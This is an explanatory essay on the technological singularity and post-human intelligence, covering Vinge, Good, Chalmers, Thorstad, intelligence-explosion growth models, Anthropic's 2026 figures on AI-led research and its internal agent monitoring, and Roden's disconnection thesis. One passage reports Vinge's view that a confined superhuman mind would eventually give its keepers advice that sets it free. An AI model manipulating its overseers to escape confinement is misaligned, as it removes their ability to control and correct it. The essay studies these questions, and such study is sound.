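# Post-human intelligence and plans for a technological singularity

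## What is meant by a singularity and by post-human intelligence

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Most people who expect one argue that it will come from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligent machines design better machines, which in turn design even better ones, at a growing pace. Some expect the beings in charge afterwards to be post-human, meaning descended from human beings or human technology but no longer human themselves. For decades the idea circulated mainly among mathematicians and science-fiction authors. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter dates its first full treatment in a respected philosophy journal to 2010. By 2026 the heads of several large AI companies were using the word to describe the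 present.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x, for example, grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. The first known use of the word for human history is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before.

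The only record is that one sentence, which contains nothing about intelligent machines and leaves open which of the two men chose the word. Later writers have read more into it. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a critical essay from December 2025, credits von Neumann with the idea that machines would one day improve their own design and so surpass human ability. The usual source for that idea is a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

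Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, put the two ideas together. He used the term "singularity" in a magazine column in 1983, but people cite the paper he wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993). In it he wrote that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He made two claims about such intelligence.

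Vinge claimed that superhuman intelligence would end the human era. He expected the technical means to create it within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would surpass us roughly as we surpass other animals, and it could use its advantage to make minds more capable than itself. The human era could end without human extinction, which Vinge lists as one possibility among several. In the best outcome he could picture, humans would become their own successors and treat kindly those who chose to stay as they were.

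Vinge also claims that people cannot foresee what follows the singularity, which he calls "a point where our models must be discarded". He had met this problem as a science-fiction writer. Writers in the genre who tried to extrapolate carefully kept running into "an opaque wall across the future", which was moving closer to the present.

The two claims are independent. Machines could overtake people in an entirely predictable way, or people could stay ahead while technology made the next fifty years impossible to forecast. Vinge does not hold strictly to the second claim, since later in the same essay he describes post-human minds that copy, merge and resize themselves. Hutter's version seems safer, and it allows for some prediction, which planning requires. He writes that society close to a singularity would become incomprehensible to present-day humans, though some general aspects of it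 may be predictable.

### Machines, altered humans and acceleration

Writers use the one word for at least three developments, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for the others.

Most people who speak of a singularity have in mind the arrival of superintelligent machines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do about any cognitive task at least as well as a typical person. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than any human being at almost all such tasks. A system could reach AGI and get no further, so Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, treats AGI as a milestone that might come before a singularity. "Far better" can mean either faster or different in kind. Vinge calls a human-equivalent mind that merely runs very fast "weakly superhuman", and reserves strong superhumanity for a difference in kind. He doubts that speed is the interesting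 part, because a dog's mind that ran for a thousand years might never arrive at a single human insight. Hutter similarly distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, a rapid growth in computing resources. He points out that if everything in a simulated society sped up uniformly, its members might notice nothing.

Human beings might also change themselves. Enhancement raises a person's abilities through drugs, genes, implants or close work with computers, while uploading means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. Vinge thought enhancement would probably be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He thought that even in 1993 someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. Ray Kurzweil, who brought the singularity to a general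 audience, expects human and machine intelligence to merge around 2045. Hutter doubts that enhancement leads far, because drugs and genetic changes run into biological limits. If a brain is attached to a computer, he argues, only the computer can keep growing, and the biological part eventually becomes superfluous. The distinction between altered people and machines may therefore not last. It still matters at the start, because some people would choose to undergo the procedure or to sell it, and others would go without. One of Vinge's informal reviewers warned him that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

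Ulam's sentence concerned something else again, a general acceleration of technology, which could continue without any mind above the human level. Vinge declined to call that a singularity. On its own, he thought, it would produce a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. The mathematics supports him up to a point. If computers double in speed every two years, their speed grows exponentially, and an exponential curve has no singular point: it is finite at every date, however distant. Hutter reserves the word for an infinite change in finite time, and he repeats an argument that shows what it would take. Suppose that AI systems do the research on faster computers, and that each doubling takes two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one because the researchers now run twice as fast, and the next takes six months.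 The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

after which speed would be infinite. The laws of physics will probably prevent that, as Hutter says, and he is content to count a vast finite change as a reasonable approximation. What turns steady acceleration into a singularity in this example is the loop in which the product does the research.

These differences help to explain why public statements in 2026 are so hard to compare. Shivam lists several. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said in March that AGI had effectively arrived. In May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", and in July Sam Altman of OpenAI said that we are in it. Altman was more guarded in his own essay of June 2025, where he described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces their successors) and denied that this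 was the same as a system rewriting its own code with complete autonomy. In October Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published in *Import AI 477* a lecture he had given at the International Monetary Fund's meeting, in which he said that the singularity had begun. He argued that AI now works at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. But he spent most of the lecture on how humanity could share the benefits. Since he could still advise economists about this, he had not yet had to discard his models, so on Vinge's definition he was describing the approach to a singularity.

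The term "post-human" does not correspond to any one of the three developments. Vinge used it in his subtitle but never defined it. A post-human need not be superintelligent, since an uploaded clerk of average ability might qualify. Likewise, a brilliant person with a good implant might outthink everyone alive and still be human. Authors define the term differently. The philosopher David Roden, for instance, requires independence from human society but no particular level of intelligence.

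### What it means to plan one

A plan for a singularity is any attempt to decide its timing, owners, goals or limits in advance. Examples include a ban on certain research, a scheme to give every citizen shares in the result, and a rule that a machine must stay disconnected from the internet.

Vinge doubted that plans could achieve much. He wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government on Earth fears it. Each advance in automation brings such an economic, military and even artistic advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also doubted that limits on a superhuman mind would work. A confined mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them helpful advice that also set it free. A mind with strict built-in rules would be less able than one without them, and competition would favour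 the more dangerous model. Yet he also wrote that "we are the initiators", and hoped that people could at least choose the starting conditions. He compared this to the small things that trigger an avalanche, but admitted that the right nudge may be hard to identify.

Vinge argues that competition makes the singularity inevitable, so his argument depends on how competitors actually behave. He offers no historical case, and his one example of a ban on thinking machines comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. Hutter is less certain. He calls it politically very difficult, though not impossible, to resist technology and market forces. He thinks a singularity is most likely to be prevented by disinclination, meaning that people choose not to go on, though he considers even this not very likely. O'Sullivan objects to calling the singularity inevitable. In his view, doing so presents a series of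 investments and decisions as a force of nature, and so leaves a small group of technologists to decide everyone's future. This does not refute Vinge, because the competition can be real and also benefit those taking part in it. But O'Sullivan is right that particular people are competing and that one can ask who they are.

### Who acts, and by what right

Two questions therefore apply to every plan: who would bring the change about or hold it back, and by what right?

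The question of who acts is about agency, the power to bring about, shape or stop a development. A useful answer names people or bodies that could do so, such as a company's board, a parliament or a treaty organisation. "Humanity" and "technology" are poor answers because neither can make decisions, such as whether to sign or cancel a contract.

The question "By what right?" is about legitimacy in the normative sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this from the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. In the descriptive sense, a government is legitimate if people believe it is. In the normative sense, it must actually have the right to rule, whatever people believe. Philosophers developed their standards of legitimacy mainly for states, which give orders and enforce them. A company that builds a superintelligence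 gives no one orders, but if Vinge is even partly right, it would change the conditions of life for everyone and leave no one a way to opt out. People demand a justification for state power because of a very similar feature.

Actual consent is the most demanding standard. It requires a surgeon to get the patient's agreement even if the operation would do him good. John Locke applied the idea to government in 1690, arguing that no one comes under another's political power without consenting, although the consent may be tacit. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under better conditions. A surgeon relies on it when she operates because the patient would have agreed if he had understood the scan.

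A fair procedure in which everyone has an equal say can bind people who disagree. If ten neighbours vote to replace their building's roof, for example, those who voted against it still pay their share. Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that democratic justification makes laws legitimate. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano adds that institutions must treat people as equals in a way that those people can recognise.

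John Rawls looked instead at the reasons that those in power can give. In his view, they rule legitimately when they act under basic principles that all reasonable citizens can endorse, whether or not anyone has voted or signed anything. A school that bans peanuts because one pupil could die of an allergy has a reason that any reasonable parent can accept, even one who finds the ban a nuisance. A school that bans pork because the head teacher's religion forbids it has no such reason. Much therefore depends on who counts as reasonable.

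The remaining standard is good results. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgement would. Pupils have reason to learn French, for example, so they ought to do the homework their teacher sets if they learn more from it than from studying as they please. David Estlund replies that superior knowledge does not make anyone the boss, and he calls the contrary belief the "expert/boss fallacy". A passenger who drives better than the driver, for instance, may still have no right to grab the wheel.

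Another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, on political authority, adds Ronald Dworkin's theory, which likens political duties to those among friends and family. That theory offers little help here, because a laboratory and the several billion people its decisions affect are strangers. The four standards can easily conflict over a single decision. If the neighbours vote seven to three for the new roof, the decision has majority support, but three of them have not consented to it and the roof may still turn out to be faulty.

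Rost argues that theories of legitimacy share a hidden assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens cannot endorse reasons they cannot follow, or check an authority's record if they no longer understand what it is doing. This is a serious objection to letting a superintelligence govern, but a weaker one to the earlier decision to build, delay or forbid one, because humans make that decision for other humans. Vinge's second claim is a problem even for that earlier decision, because if nobody can foresee what a singularity would bring, nobody can give informed consent to it or show in advance that its results will be good. Voting is less affected, since electorates and parliaments often decide in ignorance, and a fair vote can settle whether to take a risk that nobody can measure.

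## The argument for an intelligence explosion, from Good to 2026

Vinge assumed that a superhuman mind could make minds more capable than itself. The usual argument for this comes from I. J. Good, who worked on Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; often dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

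Good defines the machine as better than anyone at intellectual tasks, including machine design, so he does not have to show that a machine good at mathematics would also be good at building machines. He also assumes, without saying so, that a machine able to design a better one would do so. It might not want to, or its owners might forbid it. Good himself wanted such a machine built, and his article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. If that were true, the builders could justify their work by its benefits, but the argument about design does not by itself support the claim.

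### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that a critic would have to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. AI++ is his term for superintelligence. The argument then runs:

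1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

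Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and such a simulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to do it faster. Philosophers such as John Searle object that a machine could behave like a person and still understand nothing. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

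Premise 2 depends on the method people use to create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying brains is not obviously extendible either, because a more faithful copy is still a copy of the same brain. Machine learning is a better candidate, since its users can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Someone could still reject the premise by claiming that humans are already at the upper limit of intelligence, but that would be an odd coincidence.

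Premise 3 repeats Good's argument. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker, so it can design a better system than its maker could, and that system can design a better one still. Each step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach, say, a hundred times the human level.

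Describing intelligence as a hundred times the human level assumes that it can be measured on a single scale, but many psychologists doubt that it is a single quantity. Chalmers gives a version of the argument that does not need this assumption. It starts with any ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, since better programmers can write better programming systems. If that ability explodes, so will every other ability that rises with it. Scientific skill may well rise with programming skill, but wisdom may not, and Chalmers leaves open how many other abilities would increase.

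The phrase "absent defeaters" covers the gap that Good left between "could" and "would". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a law, or a decision not to proceed. Prinz (2013) concludes that AI++ is only as likely as the absence of defeaters. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most probable, meaning that people or the machines themselves decide not to continue. When the matter came up in his talk to cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, their consensus was that the United States government would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. The argument is compatible with people stopping the process at any point, and Chalmers makes no claim about who would have the right to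 stop it or let it continue.

### What proportionality is worth in numbers

Suppose that each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 50 generations the level is 1.1 multiplied by itself 50 times, which is about 117 times the starting level. Now take Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain, and so on. The level becomes

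1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

The machines go on improving for ever and never get more than 21% or so above where they began. Over nine-tenths of that gain comes in the first four generations. Milder rates of decline give results in between:

| Size of each gain (the first is 10%) | Level after 50 generations | Level in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the one before | 117 times | no limit |
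| 2% smaller than the one before (10%, 9.8%, 9.6%, …) | 22 times | about 130 times |
| 5% smaller than the one before (10%, 9.5%, 9.0%, …) | 6 times | 7 times |
| Half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5%, …) | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |

Chalmers's argument does not require strict proportionality. If each gain is 2% smaller than the last, the machines still reach a hundred times the starting level, although it takes them 144 generations instead of 49. If each gain is 5% smaller, they never reach that level. An intelligence explosion and a modest improvement can therefore look almost identical for the first few generations. The table also doesn't show how long either would take, since a generation might last a week or ten years.

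Chalmers thinks that proportionality is plausible because a 10% rise in ability would probably bring all sorts of breakthroughs, and so lead to a next step of more than 10%. Even among humans, he writes, the fairly small difference between Turing and an average person was enough to produce a computer rather than nothing of importance. He adds that if returns did diminish, a limited rise in intelligence together with a large rise in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

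### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that the Turing example is a single data point from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Nobody denies that returns can be high at that stage. He also argues that using the example confuses intelligence with skill at design, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Thorstad adds that the gap between Turing and an average person as designers of machines was not small.

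Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to the assumption that their intelligence would then grow fast, and for long enough to make them orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth may not be fast enough. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20 years. Many advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite in a finite time. In a 2014 model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

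Thorstad first objects that a claim this unusual needs unusually good evidence, and that a past trend is not enough. In 1960, a well-known model fitted to the population growth of the time predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He then argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In computing, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteenfold, and the industry made up the difference with more money and staff. Thorstad concedes that machines would cope better than humans with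 a growing body of knowledge, but argues that they too would run out of easy discoveries.

Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Better hardware needs mines, power stations and factories, and it is hard to believe that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

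Some limits are physical. Chips have become hard to cool, factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Designers may find a way around any given limit, but growth is likely to slow while they look for it.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that the computing power applied to chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling had grown exponentially, while performance in each field had grown linearly at best. The largest chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence kept pace with hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in those fifty years.

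Thorstad's 2022 working paper, which has the same title, uses the same evidence against Bostrom. Bostrom calculates a system's rate of improvement by dividing the design effort put into it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. For intelligence to become infinite in finite time, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a machine twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. He bases this on the claim that computing capacity doubled about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that transistor counts do not measure intelligence and that the effort was far from constant.

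The objections vary in strength. The one from chess and Go is weak because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by about ten, so steady growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers had noticed that almost any explosion disappears when measured on a logarithmic scale. The objection about ideas has much better evidence, but that evidence doesn't fully support Thorstad's conclusion. Research on chips became eighteen times less productive, yet chips kept improving on schedule because research effort grew even faster. Human effort cannot grow like that for long, so the best reply to Thorstad depends on whether machine effort could. His case is also stronger against Bostrom's 18 months than against Chalmers, who allows decades and whose argument does not require growth to accelerate.

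### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

Hutter agrees with most of Chalmers's analysis but says it doesn't address what exactly would explode. Computing power could, but more of it adds speed, which only sometimes helps. If a thinker speeds up while its surroundings stay the same, it has more time to reflect on each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of reflection. For example, a scientist who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for cells to grow. The extra reflection should improve decisions up to a point, but Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information.

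He also doubts that intelligence can rise without bound. He and a colleague have defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed the definition as a formula that scores every agent between zero and one. The highest score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run. Noughts and crosses is a simple example of a ceiling. A child can learn the perfect strategy, and a player who thinks a billion times faster cannot play any better. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every line to the end would take more computation than our universe allows, so programs can only approach it gradually.

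Hutter uses chess to show how a change of scale can make steady progress look like an explosion. If a program's intelligence I rises steadily towards a perfect score of 1, the rescaled measure 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity, even though the program's play hardly changes as it nears perfection. He adds that a tiny advantage near the upper limit might still decide everything, as split seconds do in a race. Hutter thinks that humans are well below the limit, but says he cannot rule out that we are already close.

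This is a better reason to worry about Chalmers's third premise than a shortage of computing power. Faster hardware would make AI++ arrive sooner if each generation can design a significantly better one, but would help much less otherwise. Hutter goes further and considers an intelligence explosion implausible in a simulated society with fixed computing resources, even if its algorithms improved. Later estimates of what better software alone could do are more optimistic.

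### MacAskill and Moorhouse's reply

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept that ideas get harder to find and build it into their model. Their claim is that research effort will grow fast enough to outrun the difficulty. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would be needed to make the same contribution, and estimate its growth from current trends:

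- Developers use about 4.5 times as much computation each year to train the largest models, and better algorithms make each unit of it go about three times as far. Together that is more than a tenfold yearly increase in effective training.
- The cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5 times. The number of AI workers of a fixed quality could therefore grow about 25 times a year.

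Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year, so growth of 2,400% a year is at least 600 times as fast. This difference matters little while AI systems contribute little to research, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI effort will likely equal human effort within two decades, and possibly within a few years.

They then ask how much extra effort would squeeze a century of technological progress into ten years. Their model, which they take from the economics of growth, is

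growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β),

where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, which allows for researchers duplicating each other's work: a hundred times as many people make progress only about thirty times as fast. They set β at 2.4, which represents Thorstad's pond. When technology has doubled, the same researchers improve it at about a fifth of the old rate. With human researchers increasing by 4% a year, the model gives steady technological growth of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

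Making progress ten times as fast at once takes 21.5 times as many researchers, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. To keep it that fast as ideas get harder to find, the number of researchers must then grow by 40% a year, or 29-fold over ten years. Research effort must therefore grow about 620-fold in total, or roughly double every year for a decade if the growth is spread evenly. In the conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, AI research effort still rises fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the model, this produces more than three centuries of progress.

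Getting there requires a great many AI researchers of roughly human quality and enough computers to run them, but not the proportionality thesis. A faster scenario, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a software feedback loop, does depend on something close to proportionality. In this scenario, AI systems improve the algorithms, and the improved systems improve them again without any new hardware. The loop keeps its pace only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance, over many doublings. Most technologies fail this test. The first office photocopiers, for example, saved time for the engineers who were designing better ones, but this did not lead to accelerating progress. For software, past estimates suggest that doubling the effort has usually more than doubled performance. With some data to draw on, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating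 loop at roughly even, whereas Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Their answer to the bottleneck objection is less convincing. They point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug trials remain slow. That supports the case for a century of progress in general, but not for an explosion in AI itself, which depends on slow steps such as building chip factories that no advance in mathematics can make up for. They also expect AI researchers to design far better experiments and replace some of them with simulations, which seems reasonable for chemistry but less plausible for factories. To their credit, they report a calculation that weakens their case. If extra researchers soon spend most of their time waiting for experiments, so that progress grows only with the logarithm of their number, then ten million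 times the effort raises technological growth to just under 20% a year. That is about thirteen times the 1.5% a year they take as normal in this calculation, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find, and they concede that the case is then no longer clear.

The paper also provides a measure of performance that grows exponentially, which Thorstad said nobody had produced. The length of the machine-learning tasks that the best models can generally complete, measured by how long human experts take, had been doubling about every seven months. Task length is not the same as intelligence, and these tasks were well-defined and gave quick feedback. But task length is closer than a chess rating to what premise 3 requires, because the tasks are a sample of the work of building AI systems.

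### The evidence of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published a direct measurement of how much of its research its own models do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company graded Slack messages and other records of its work on a scale devised by the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, called "leads", an AI system completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervises. The company's model Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and it was not fully autonomous in any area.

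Anthropic made this assessment itself, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports its admission that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. If the 26% figure is right, measures a share of working time, and Claude does its part instantly, the whole would run 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true speedup could be higher because collaboration also saves time, but it cannot be enormous while people still do or closely direct most of the work.

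Anthropic's reports on the speed of its research fit this. In its August risk report, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI makes its research significantly faster, but that it does not believe AI has doubled the pace. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September, Anthropic likewise found no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. Cunningham and co-authors estimated the strength of the feedback loops in AI research and concluded that they are not yet self-sustaining. These findings describe the present, and the loops could still become self-sustaining later.

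At least one of Thorstad's bottlenecks has already appeared. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that the employees who review code became the constraint as Claude produced more of it. Anthropic could remove this bottleneck by having AI systems review the code, but fewer people would then know what is in it. The Decoder reports that the company considers a general stall unlikely because it sees no flattening in the trends so far. This is only mild reassurance because, as the table above shows, it is hard to tell early on whether gains will soon level off.

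By mid-October there was no newer measurement to settle the question. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reports the opinion of Ben Horowitz, an investor with money in the industry, that four conditions for models to build improved successors remain unmet.

The figures are relevant to Chalmers's premises. He allowed that the loop might begin with systems below the human level overall, provided they could help make better ones, and Claude's work at Anthropic appears to be an early, supervised case. The figures provide very little evidence about proportionality, because every row of the table, including the last, would still be possible even if Claude led 100% of the work. Testing proportionality would require measuring how much each of several generations of models added to the next, after subtracting what came from extra chips and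 staff.

They are more informative about who is acting. When Claude "leads", an employee has written the instruction and another may be reviewing the result. Anthropic's managers choose what the models work on and could stop that work. How much the staff can see is less certain. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect, and that a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reached a person.

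## Roden's account of what a post-human would be

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, David Roden (2013) argues that a post-human is something that came out of human society and that technology has enabled to live without it. Claude is not post-human by this definition, however much of its research Anthropic hands over to the model, because Claude still needs people to run the power stations and replace broken chips.

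Roden starts from the claim that descendants of present-day humans could stop being human through technical alteration over time. This is more modest than Vinge's prediction, because it does not depend on an intelligence explosion or any other particular technology. Roden thinks the claim is hard to deny, because evolution has produced new forms of life before, including humans, and he sees nothing special about the present that would rule out something comparable in future.

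Roden's claim is only about what could exist, not about whether post-humans would be an improvement. In a 2015 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the legal philosopher John Danaher contrasts him with transhumanists, who want to use technology to increase the qualities humanists already admire in people, such as rationality and autonomy.

### The Wide Human and the two conditions

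Roden uses the name "Wide Human" for people together with the technical and social system they maintain, including languages, legal codes, cities and computer networks. The people and the system depend on each other. A city would stop working without its inhabitants, and the inhabitants could not do long division without numerals and a method learned from others. Anything that depends on the system for its own functioning and contributes to it belongs to the Wide Human. By this test, toothbrushes, mobile phones and farm animals are "wide humans".

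Roden uses the word "human" in this odd way because technology has long shaped human biology. Dairy farming, which he dates to around 10,000 BC, favoured people who could digest milk as adults, so early herders changed the bodies of their descendants without meaning to.

He defines descent just as broadly. Something is a wide descendant of humanity if it results from a technically mediated process, and if the cause of that process was either part of the Wide Human or another wide descendant. A robot that an engineer builds is a wide descendant, and so is a robot that the first robot builds. A wide descendant is post-human if and only if it meets one of two conditions:

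1. It has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration.
2. It is a wide descendant of a being that has done so.

Roden calls this the disconnection thesis. A hermit who walks into the forest is not post-human, because no technical alteration took him out of the system. The condition about descendants covers beings that never belonged to the system, such as machines built by other machines that had already left it.

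Under that condition, a descendant of those machines that came back and took a warehouse job would be both a wide human and a post-human. It would be a wide human because it would depend on the human system and contribute to it, and post-human because of its ancestry. In a later paper, *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) avoids this problem by requiring a post-human to be currently acting outside the Wide Human.

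The later paper also limits disconnection to agents, since otherwise every ruin and discarded phone would become post-human once it stopped serving a human function. An agent in this sense needs only some "functional autonomy", the capacity to exploit its surroundings to survive while becoming useful to other things. It need not reason, talk or follow moral rules. Kasper Raus, who reviewed Roden's 2014 book *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, would have liked more on the difference between agency and moral agency, because post-humans might have one without the other.

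### Why Roden needs no human essence

A human essence is a property that nothing can lack and still be human. If rationality were part of that essence, for example, a descendant who lost it would no longer be human. Roden admits that essences would be convenient, because we could judge each kind of post-human by asking what it had lost and how much that mattered. If being a moral person were essential, descendants who were no longer moral persons would clearly have lost something.

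Roden gives up this method because he doubts that essences explain anything. Natural selection works on differences between particular organisms and can produce a species without any shared form. Some philosophers therefore treat a species as one large individual, spread out in space and time, and Roden treats the Wide Human the same way. Becoming post-human then means separating from the Wide Human, like a branch coming off a tree. To find out whether something has become post-human, one checks whether it is still part of the Wide Human, whatever its other characteristics.

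The bioethicist Nicholas Agar also does not appeal to essences. He proposes that radically enhanced people would be post-human only if they formed a population reproductively isolated from everyone else. Roden replies that laboratories can already move genes across species barriers, and that the test does not apply to beings that do not reproduce sexually, such as software.

Someone who watched only for detachment could miss the change that mattered most. In Utopia or Dystopia's *The King of Weird Futures*, the essayist Rick Searle doubts that a break with the Wide Human would produce anything stranger than what might develop inside it. Animals stranded on an island can quickly diverge from their mainland relatives, but technology now develops fast and all over the world, and the human system has much more leverage than a breakaway enclave. A superintelligence that controlled every government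 but still relied on human electricians would not be post-human by Roden's test. Roden can fairly answer that he set out to define the post-human, not everything that might transform the world.

### Bostrom's definition and three test cases

Nick Bostrom, whose model of an intelligence explosion Thorstad criticised, defines a post-human in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) as a being with at least one central capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities: healthspan (staying fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body), cognition, and emotion (enjoying life and responding appropriately to events and other people).

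Roden objects that this assumes post-humans will have more of what we already value. He imagines beings who think together in some rich format that makes language unnecessary. They might lose the ability to hold a belief such as "snow is white" and gain an ability we have no concept for. The Borg in *Star Trek* are formidable as a group, but each member is less able to reflect and act independently than an ordinary person.

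Three invented cases show how far apart the two definitions are.

A bookkeeper has her brain scanned and continues her job as software, paying taxes and renting space on a server. By Roden's definition she is a wide descendant but not a post-human, because she still depends on the human system and contributes to it. By Bostrom's definition she is post-human if she can stay well and productive for five hundred years, even if she is no cleverer than before, but probably not if the software will decay after thirty years.

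If parents edited their children's genes to keep them healthy until the age of 200, and the children grew up in ordinary cities and went to ordinary schools, Bostrom would call the children post-human but Roden would not. If the editing also left them unable to have children with anyone outside the group, Agar would also call them post-human, but Roden still would not. He would do so only if the alteration enabled them to live outside the Wide Human altogether, perhaps because they no longer used anything like human language or institutions. Roden says that such a separation could be gradual and could stop halfway.

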